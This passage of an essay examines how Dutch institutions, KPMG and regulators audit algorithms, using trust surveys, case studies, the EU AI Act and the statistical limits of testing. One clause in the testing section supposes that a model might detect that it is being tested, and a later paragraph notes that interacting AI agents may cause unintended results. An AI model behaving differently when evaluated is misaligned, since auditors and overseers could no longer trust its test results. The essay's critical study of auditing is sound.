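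Rotterdam's use of an algorithm to help select welfare recipients for re-examination provides a test of their claim. According to a government answer in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, the city's internal auditors concluded that the developers had thought carefully about how to prevent bias. The data contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. But the city's independent court of audit pointed out that another characteristic, speaking ability, could indirectly reveal a person's ethnic origin.

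An auditor could have spotted the problem with speaking ability from a list of the inputs, without following the calculations. Finding out how much it mattered required running the model and comparing its results for different groups. Van Praat and Klous are therefore right that an auditor need not understand every step inside an algorithm, but their claim is wrong if it means that the auditor can approve the organisation's procedures without testing the algorithm.

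Good procedures and testing before launch may still not be enough. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, recounts an experiment that Amsterdam began in 2021 to show that AI could detect welfare fraud both ethically and effectively. The city's model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the city used a type of model that prioritizes explainability. A critic quoted by the Pulitzer Center nevertheless saw "unfixable" problems in using it on real people. The city revised the model when tests revealed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in a real-world pilot, so the city scrapped the system.

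In the 2022 *Compact* article *Zonder gedegen validatie van algoritme geen publiek vertrouwen meer* ("Without thorough validation of algorithms, no more public trust"), KPMG presented a method for independently validating risk models. This goes further than the 2018 article towards examining the algorithm itself, and it is also another service KPMG can sell.

Another difficulty is what an audit opinion promises. Financial auditors give "reasonable" assurance, because they work with samples and estimates and cannot rule out clever fraud. EU rules for audits of large online platforms use the same standard. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) reports Google's objection that auditors may interpret this standard inconsistently in such a new field. It also cites Gow and Kells, two critics of financial auditing, who argue that such terms deliberately "border on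 nonsense". If auditors also keep their methods secret, the public can only transfer its distrust from the algorithm to the auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes this problem with Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust". Botsman's doubts about accountants would then apply to algorithm audits too.

### AI In Control and the Amsterdam assessment

KPMG turned the idea into a service called AI In Control, with Klous as its global lead. The financial news site Stockwatch carried the announcement. The service aims for integrity, explainability, fairness and agility in algorithms. It helps clients design rules for building and monitoring AI, and reviews their algorithms and the controls around them. O'Neil collaborated through her own firm, which audits algorithms, and hoped to use KPMG's experience in technology risk to "scale up the algorithm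 review process."

O'Neil, a well-known critic of algorithms, brought expertise to the service, but she also had a business interest in its success. Designing a client's controls and then assessing them creates a further conflict, because a firm would be reluctant to find fault with its own work. Independence rules restrict financial auditors from checking their own work for the same reason. A trustworthy opinion on the controls would therefore have to come from someone else.

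KPMG showcased Amsterdam's system for handling residents' reports about public space, such as rubbish on the street. Its algorithm identified the type of problem and the department that should deal with it, and the city planned to use it to set priorities as well. KPMG warned that the algorithm might learn misleading patterns from data such as the location of a problem. For example, if residents of one district report more often, an algorithm could treat their willingness to complain as a sign of greater need and send the cleaners there first.

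Neither KPMG nor the city appears to have published the assessment's conclusions. KPMG's later account, *City of Amsterdam*, mentions that the firm helped identify risks and developed a governance framework, but it lists no risks and reports no changes to the system. The case is therefore evidence that a city was willing to use the service, but not that the service improved the algorithm.

The city's own description provides more detail. The Algorithm Register's *Reports public space*, an entry last changed in September 2025 in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, explains how the system works:

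1. It splits the text of a report into words.
2. It gives each word a weight that depends on how distinctive the word is. In the standard version of this method, the weight is the word's frequency in the report multiplied by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of reports in the collection and *n* the number that contain the word. Among the 300,000 reports on which the city first trained the system, a word found in half of them would get a factor of 0.7, and a word found in 3,000 a factor of 4.6.
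3. A statistical model, logistic regression, uses these weights to estimate which category fits best.
4. If the model is less than 40% certain, an employee decides.

The system scores 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many reports of each type it finds with how often its labels are correct. The city sees few risks, since a mistake only delays a report until someone corrects it by hand. Materiality is therefore low by van Praat and Klous's standard, which makes this an easy first case for AI In Control. Materiality would rise if the system also set priorities. Leaving out location data would not eliminate the risk that KPMG identified, because residents may type street names, and rare words get high weights. The city could check for this risk by comparing how long reports from different districts take to reach the right department, but the entry doesn't describe such a comparison.

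### Influence and resemblance

The book's best-documented influence is on later work by its own authors and their colleagues. Digital Podcast's *Accounting as a Model for AI Ethics* presents Klous's work on auditing algorithms as following on from his two books. Wielaard and van Praat both contributed to a study of algorithms by the NBA, the accountants' body, alongside staff from the NBA, PwC, Deloitte and EY. The idea had thus reached all four of the largest accountancy firms, and the other three share KPMG's interest in it. It also became narrower. The 2018 article leaves out the MAD principles and the million eyes, and keeps mainly the part of the book that auditors could carry out themselves. A December 2019 article in Compact returned to collective checking by proposing peer reviews of algorithms.

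The book's influence on public bodies is harder to establish. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2019), a set of parliamentary questions and answers from the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary for the interior said Amsterdam wanted to develop audits for the algorithms it made or bought. He thought others could learn from these audits, but mentioned neither KPMG nor the book.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's framework resembles Klous's ideas even more closely. It covers governance, model and data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics, which overlap heavily with the five themes Klous proposed in 2017 for supervising the tax authority. Klous, Wielaard and KPMG do not appear in the framework's list of sources, though the Court calls that list incomplete. The list does include older IT audit standards, and Klous also drew on that tradition, which is enough to explain the resemblance.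 It also includes Amsterdam's model rules for municipal algorithms, so Klous's work for the city might have reached the Court indirectly, but no document confirms this.

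## Has the diagnosis held up since large AI models arrived?

The Dutch edition of Klous and Wielaard's book appeared five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The book is about algorithms that score, sort and recommend, not models that attempt almost any task a user types in. Its diagnosis makes three claims, which could each be right or wrong on its own: trust in algorithms is scarce, even among people who use them carelessly; transparency does not cure distrust; and independent auditors should check the algorithms.

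### How much people trust AI

KPMG has the longest series of Dutch figures. Since 2019 it has regularly asked about a thousand people whether their trust in algorithms has risen or fallen. The figures below for 2020 and 2022 come from its *Onderzoek Vertrouwen van de Nederlandse burger in Algoritmes* (2022), and the later ones from its *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2023* (2023), *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2024* (2025) and *Nationale onderzoek AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025).

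| Year | Trust fell | Trust rose | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15% | 12% | −3 |
| 2022 | 24% | 6% | −18 |
| 2023 | 22% | 7% | −15 |
| 2024 | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| 2025 | 15% | 31% | +16 |

These figures are shares of respondents, not changes in the level of trust. KPMG confused the two in 2023 when it wrote that trust had fallen by 22%, although 71% of respondents had reported no change. The worst result dates from the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the balance improved as people got to know the new models. KPMG attributes the earlier decline to news about the childcare-benefits scandal and similar incidents, and the recovery to better and more familiar AI. Both explanations are plausible, but KPMG didn't test them.

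The average score also rose, from 5.3 out of 10 in December 2024 to 5.8 in October 2025, but KPMG changed the survey in between. In 2025 it questioned only people who had heard of AI, which excluded 11% of the population, and it asked about "AI" instead of "algorithms and AI". Excluding these people can hardly explain the whole rise. If they would have given an average score of 4, the overall average would have been 5.6 (0.89 × 5.8 + 0.11 × 4). For it to be 5.3, they would have had to average about 1.3, close to the lowest possible score. The effect of the new wording is harder to estimate, because "AI" may remind people of ChatGPT and "algorithm" of a fraud-detection model.

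That difference matters because the book is largely about what institutions do with algorithms, and someone who is happy with a chatbot can still distrust the tax authority. In 2025, 38% of KPMG's respondents trusted the government to use AI responsibly and 53% did not.

Use of AI has grown faster than trust in it. In 2024, 35% of respondents used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. A year later, 67% of those who had heard of AI used it, or at least about 60% of the whole population. Only 37% trusted AI to give the right answers. High use and low trust can both be true because people can use a source they doubt if they check it, and 80% of those who used AI at work told KPMG that they always checked.

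A second survey casts doubt on that answer. In the Dutch results of the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 66% admitted relying on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy. The two samples differ, but if 80% really always checked, no more than 20% could have done this. Many people probably check less than they like to think, as Wielaard suspected in 2017. The same study found that 33% of the Dutch were willing to trust AI, 49% thought its risks outweighed its benefits and 35% considered current safeguards sufficient.

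KPMG has a commercial interest in finding that trust is low but can be repaired, because it sells services meant to make AI trustworthy. Its reports from 2023 onwards end with an advertisement for them. The Melbourne study is a useful check because the university's researchers led its design, data collection and analysis, although KPMG's name is on it too. It gives a gloomier picture than KPMG's own survey of the same year, so there is no sign that KPMG exaggerated distrust.

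Data from 2026 cover AI use better than trust in AI. The Dutch statistics office CBS reports in *AI-gebruik bedrijven ruim verdubbeld, sterkste toename in mkb* (2026) that four in ten companies now use AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier. According to a press release in Computable, *Nederlanders voelen zich verantwoordelijk voor oncontroleerbare AI-fouten* (2026), 82% of respondents want a human always to check AI's answers. In Germany, the polling firm Ipsos found in its 2026 AI Monitor that a majority use AI but do not trust it. Trust still seems to lag behind use, but the Dutch figures no longer show trust falling.

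### What registers did for trust

A 2023 KPMG survey offers a modest test of Wielaard's view that transparency is a poor remedy for distrust. Asked how algorithm registers had affected their trust, 12% of respondents said the registers had raised it, 11% said they had lowered it, and 45% had noticed no change. Only 9% knew of the Dutch government's register, so some of those who reported an effect had probably never heard of it before the survey.

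A year later, KPMG asked what people would need in order to trust algorithms and AI more. The most popular answer, at 47%, was more transparency and explanation from the organisations that use them, just ahead of better regulation at 46%. This can be consistent with the 12%, because the two questions measured different things. The earlier question was about the past effect of one kind of transparency, a public list that few people had seen. The later one was about how people expected to react to explanations they had not yet received, and their actual reactions may differ.

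KPMG also explained in 2024 what a register is for and then asked whether registers increase trust. Of the respondents, 36% said yes and 34% said no, yet KPMG claimed in the heading above these figures that registers raise trust. It also found that people who understand the opportunities and risks of algorithms trust them more, and concluded that understanding leads to trust. But people who already like the technology may simply read more about it.

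The register is also too incomplete to fairly test what openness can do. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), criticised the register in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). Ministries had identified 370 algorithms when they took stock for the EU's AI law, but at the end of 2025 the register held only 232 from central government. Many municipalities had registered none. Nearly a fifth of the entries added or changed in the second half of 2025 concerned secure email or removing names from documents, while 15% concerned municipal welfare and care. Registration is still not compulsory, although the government announced in 2022 that it would be.

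Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, found the gap between 370 and 232 by comparing the two lists. The register was thus useful to a few experts even though it did little for the general public, which fits the arrangement in which many people's blind trust depends on the informed trust of a few.

The surveys do not show whether Wielaard is right. The AP regards public trust as fragile and closely tied to transparency, which is nearly the opposite of his view. To find out which view is right, researchers would have to run an experiment that gives explanations to some randomly chosen people and not to others.

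### Checking the government's algorithms

The childcare-benefits scandal, which led to the cabinet's resignation in January 2021, is the strongest Dutch argument for outside checks. The Netherlands Court of Audit has since examined nine other government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*, 2022).

The tax authority still had serious problems with its models years after the scandal. It uses more than a hundred models to select tax returns and other cases for inspection, and in 2025 the AP examined how it justified them. Staff had based many selection criteria on general experience or not recorded their reasons. For some models, the tax authority did not know whether a human was involved in the decision. It had carried out a privacy assessment for only a small share of them, and it had no uniform method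 for developing models lawfully. The AP urgently asked for an improvement plan and will follow the work for several years.

In 2017 Klous called for outside supervision of this same authority, arguing that good internal organisation was not enough. These findings support him, though less so his choice of inspectors, because the Court of Audit and the AP are public bodies. The AP could also impose fines, and had already fined the tax authority for discriminatory processing. Regular inspection still depends on funding, and in a paper on democratic control of algorithms, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for sufficient funding for independent periodic checks.

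### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, makes some checking compulsory. It treats uses such as recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, and providers of such systems must show in a "conformity assessment" that they meet requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of these uses, however, the provider may do the assessment itself. Hartmann and colleagues (2024) see this as a regulatory gap and want third-party audits, with access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

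The high-risk rules are also late. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and Computable now reports that human oversight of hiring and lending will become compulsory in December 2027. In February 2026, the AP judged progress on supervision and technical standards insufficient. Of about ten expected standards, only the quality management standard was far enough along for consultation later that year. Funding for the AP's own supervision was not settled either.

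Without standards, auditors lack the agreed criteria that their formula depends on. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), a paper that proposes a method for verifying compliance, describes a persistent gap between what the law requires and the means of showing that a system meets those requirements. Measuring whether a system is fair takes an organisation much longer than adopting a fairness policy.

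The EU has chosen a public supervisor for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the act has allowed the Commission to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Do people want accountants to do it?

The public also prefers regulators to third parties, such as accountants, for supervising algorithms. In 2023, 41% of KPMG's respondents chose regulators and 19% chose third parties. In 2024 the figures were 30% and 16%. In 2025, 71% of those who wanted supervision named regulators and 35% named independent third parties, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer that year.

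KPMG's summaries obscure this preference. In 2023 it wrote that a large part of the public wanted independent third parties "such as accountants and regulators", grouping its own profession with regulators, who were twice as popular. In the same passage, it questioned whether the government had the capacity to supervise algorithms properly. That is a reasonable question given the AP's funding problems, but KPMG itself offers an alternative to government supervision.

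Accountants then damaged their own case. In April 2024 the PCAOB (2024), the American body that oversees auditors, fined KPMG's Dutch audit firm $25 million, its largest fine until then. From 2017 to 2022, hundreds of employees had shared answers to compulsory training tests, including some on professional ethics and independence. The PCAOB permanently barred the head of the audit practice, who had taken part, from working for firms it oversees. The firm also told investigators that it had not known about the sharing before a whistleblower's report in July 2022, although members of the two boards that reviewed this statement had shared answers themselves. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

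The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, announced in *Deloitte, PwC and EY fined for exam fraud, now under intensive supervision* (2025) that KPMG's three large rivals had also received American fines, of $2.5 million to $3 million each, and called the fraud a sign of a deeper problem. Even the profession's own magazine, *Accountant*, concluded in *Lessen uit een ongemakkelijk dossier* (2026) that the fraud had damaged the sector's integrity.

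The sanction concerned KPMG's audit firm, not the advisory firm that publishes the trust surveys, and the PCAOB made no finding about audits of algorithms. The sanction therefore does not show that KPMG's opinions on algorithms are wrong. But people who cannot judge such an opinion have to rely on the auditor's reputation, and Botsman had already warned that accountants had little of it left.

The affair also shows a weakness of checking procedures. Anyone who had assessed KPMG from its training records would have learned that its staff had passed their ethics tests, but not how. It took a whistleblower and two public regulators to find that out, so private auditors of algorithms would need a strong supervisor of their own.

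### From procedures to tests

Van Praat and Klous argued in 2018 that auditors did not need to know how an algorithm worked internally and could assess the organisation around it. Van Praat, now a KPMG partner, asks more of auditors in *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* (Compact, September 2025). The article distinguishes "qualitative" testing of an organisation's policies, records and controls from "quantitative" testing of the system itself. Van Praat writes that certifying the management system alone cannot provide the assurance that the AI Act requires, and that high-risk systems require more quantitative testing.

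The article's example is SmartLoan-App, a fictional system that decides who gets a loan. To test its fairness, auditors first check whether the company has a policy against bias. They then compare approval rates between groups, for example by calculating the statistical parity difference:

difference = share of group A approved − share of group B approved

If the system approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the company has to justify the difference of 15 percentage points. To test reliability, auditors rerun old applications through the system and check whether the scores stay the same. They can also build a simple model of their own for comparison, or try unusual inputs designed to make the system fail.

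These methods work well for loans because the task is narrow. Each applicant supplies the same few facts, the system gives one of three answers, and the lender eventually learns who repays. A general-purpose model accepts any text, may answer the same question differently twice, and performs tasks that its maker never listed. Auditors can't draw a representative sample of everything people might ask it.

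Rare failures are particularly hard to rule out by testing. An auditor who runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, since (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions daily could still fail almost 100,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

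Outsiders can nevertheless catch common failures. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the AP tested four well-known chatbots as voting advisers. It used statements from two established voting guides to build voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties, then asked the chatbots to recommend three parties for each profile. They recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for most left-wing profiles and the PVV for most right-wing ones, and almost never a party in the centre. The AP knew which party each profile belonged to, so it had the independent "truth" that O'Neil wanted evaluators to use. It could not find out why the chatbots gave this advice because it had no access to the models.

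Organisations that build on someone else's model have the same difficulty. A bank can fully document its own procedures without knowing what data the model learned from or when the supplier will change the model. The AP also warns about systems in which several AI agents (models that act on their own) each perform part of a task. Even if each agent has safeguards, their interaction may produce results nobody intended. This is also a problem for the book's principle of modularity, because checking each module separately would not reveal such results.

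Even a good test covers only the version that the auditor tested. In Compact, Van Praat therefore advises auditors to report whether a system met the criteria at the time of the assessment, because no test can guarantee how it will behave later. He also wants them to disclose any limits on their access to the training data or the algorithm.

This caution matters most for general-purpose models, because their makers replace them often and a new version can be worse in some respects. According to the AP, some models released in the second half of 2025 made things up less often than their predecessors, and others more often. An audit opinion on the old version would be weak evidence about the new one, so auditors would have to repeat their tests after each release.

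Between audits, supervisors could learn from incidents that organisations report themselves, as Klous proposed for data analysis in 2017. But the AP finds that incidents with algorithms and AI often remain hidden, and that organisations are not preparing well enough for the reports the law will require.
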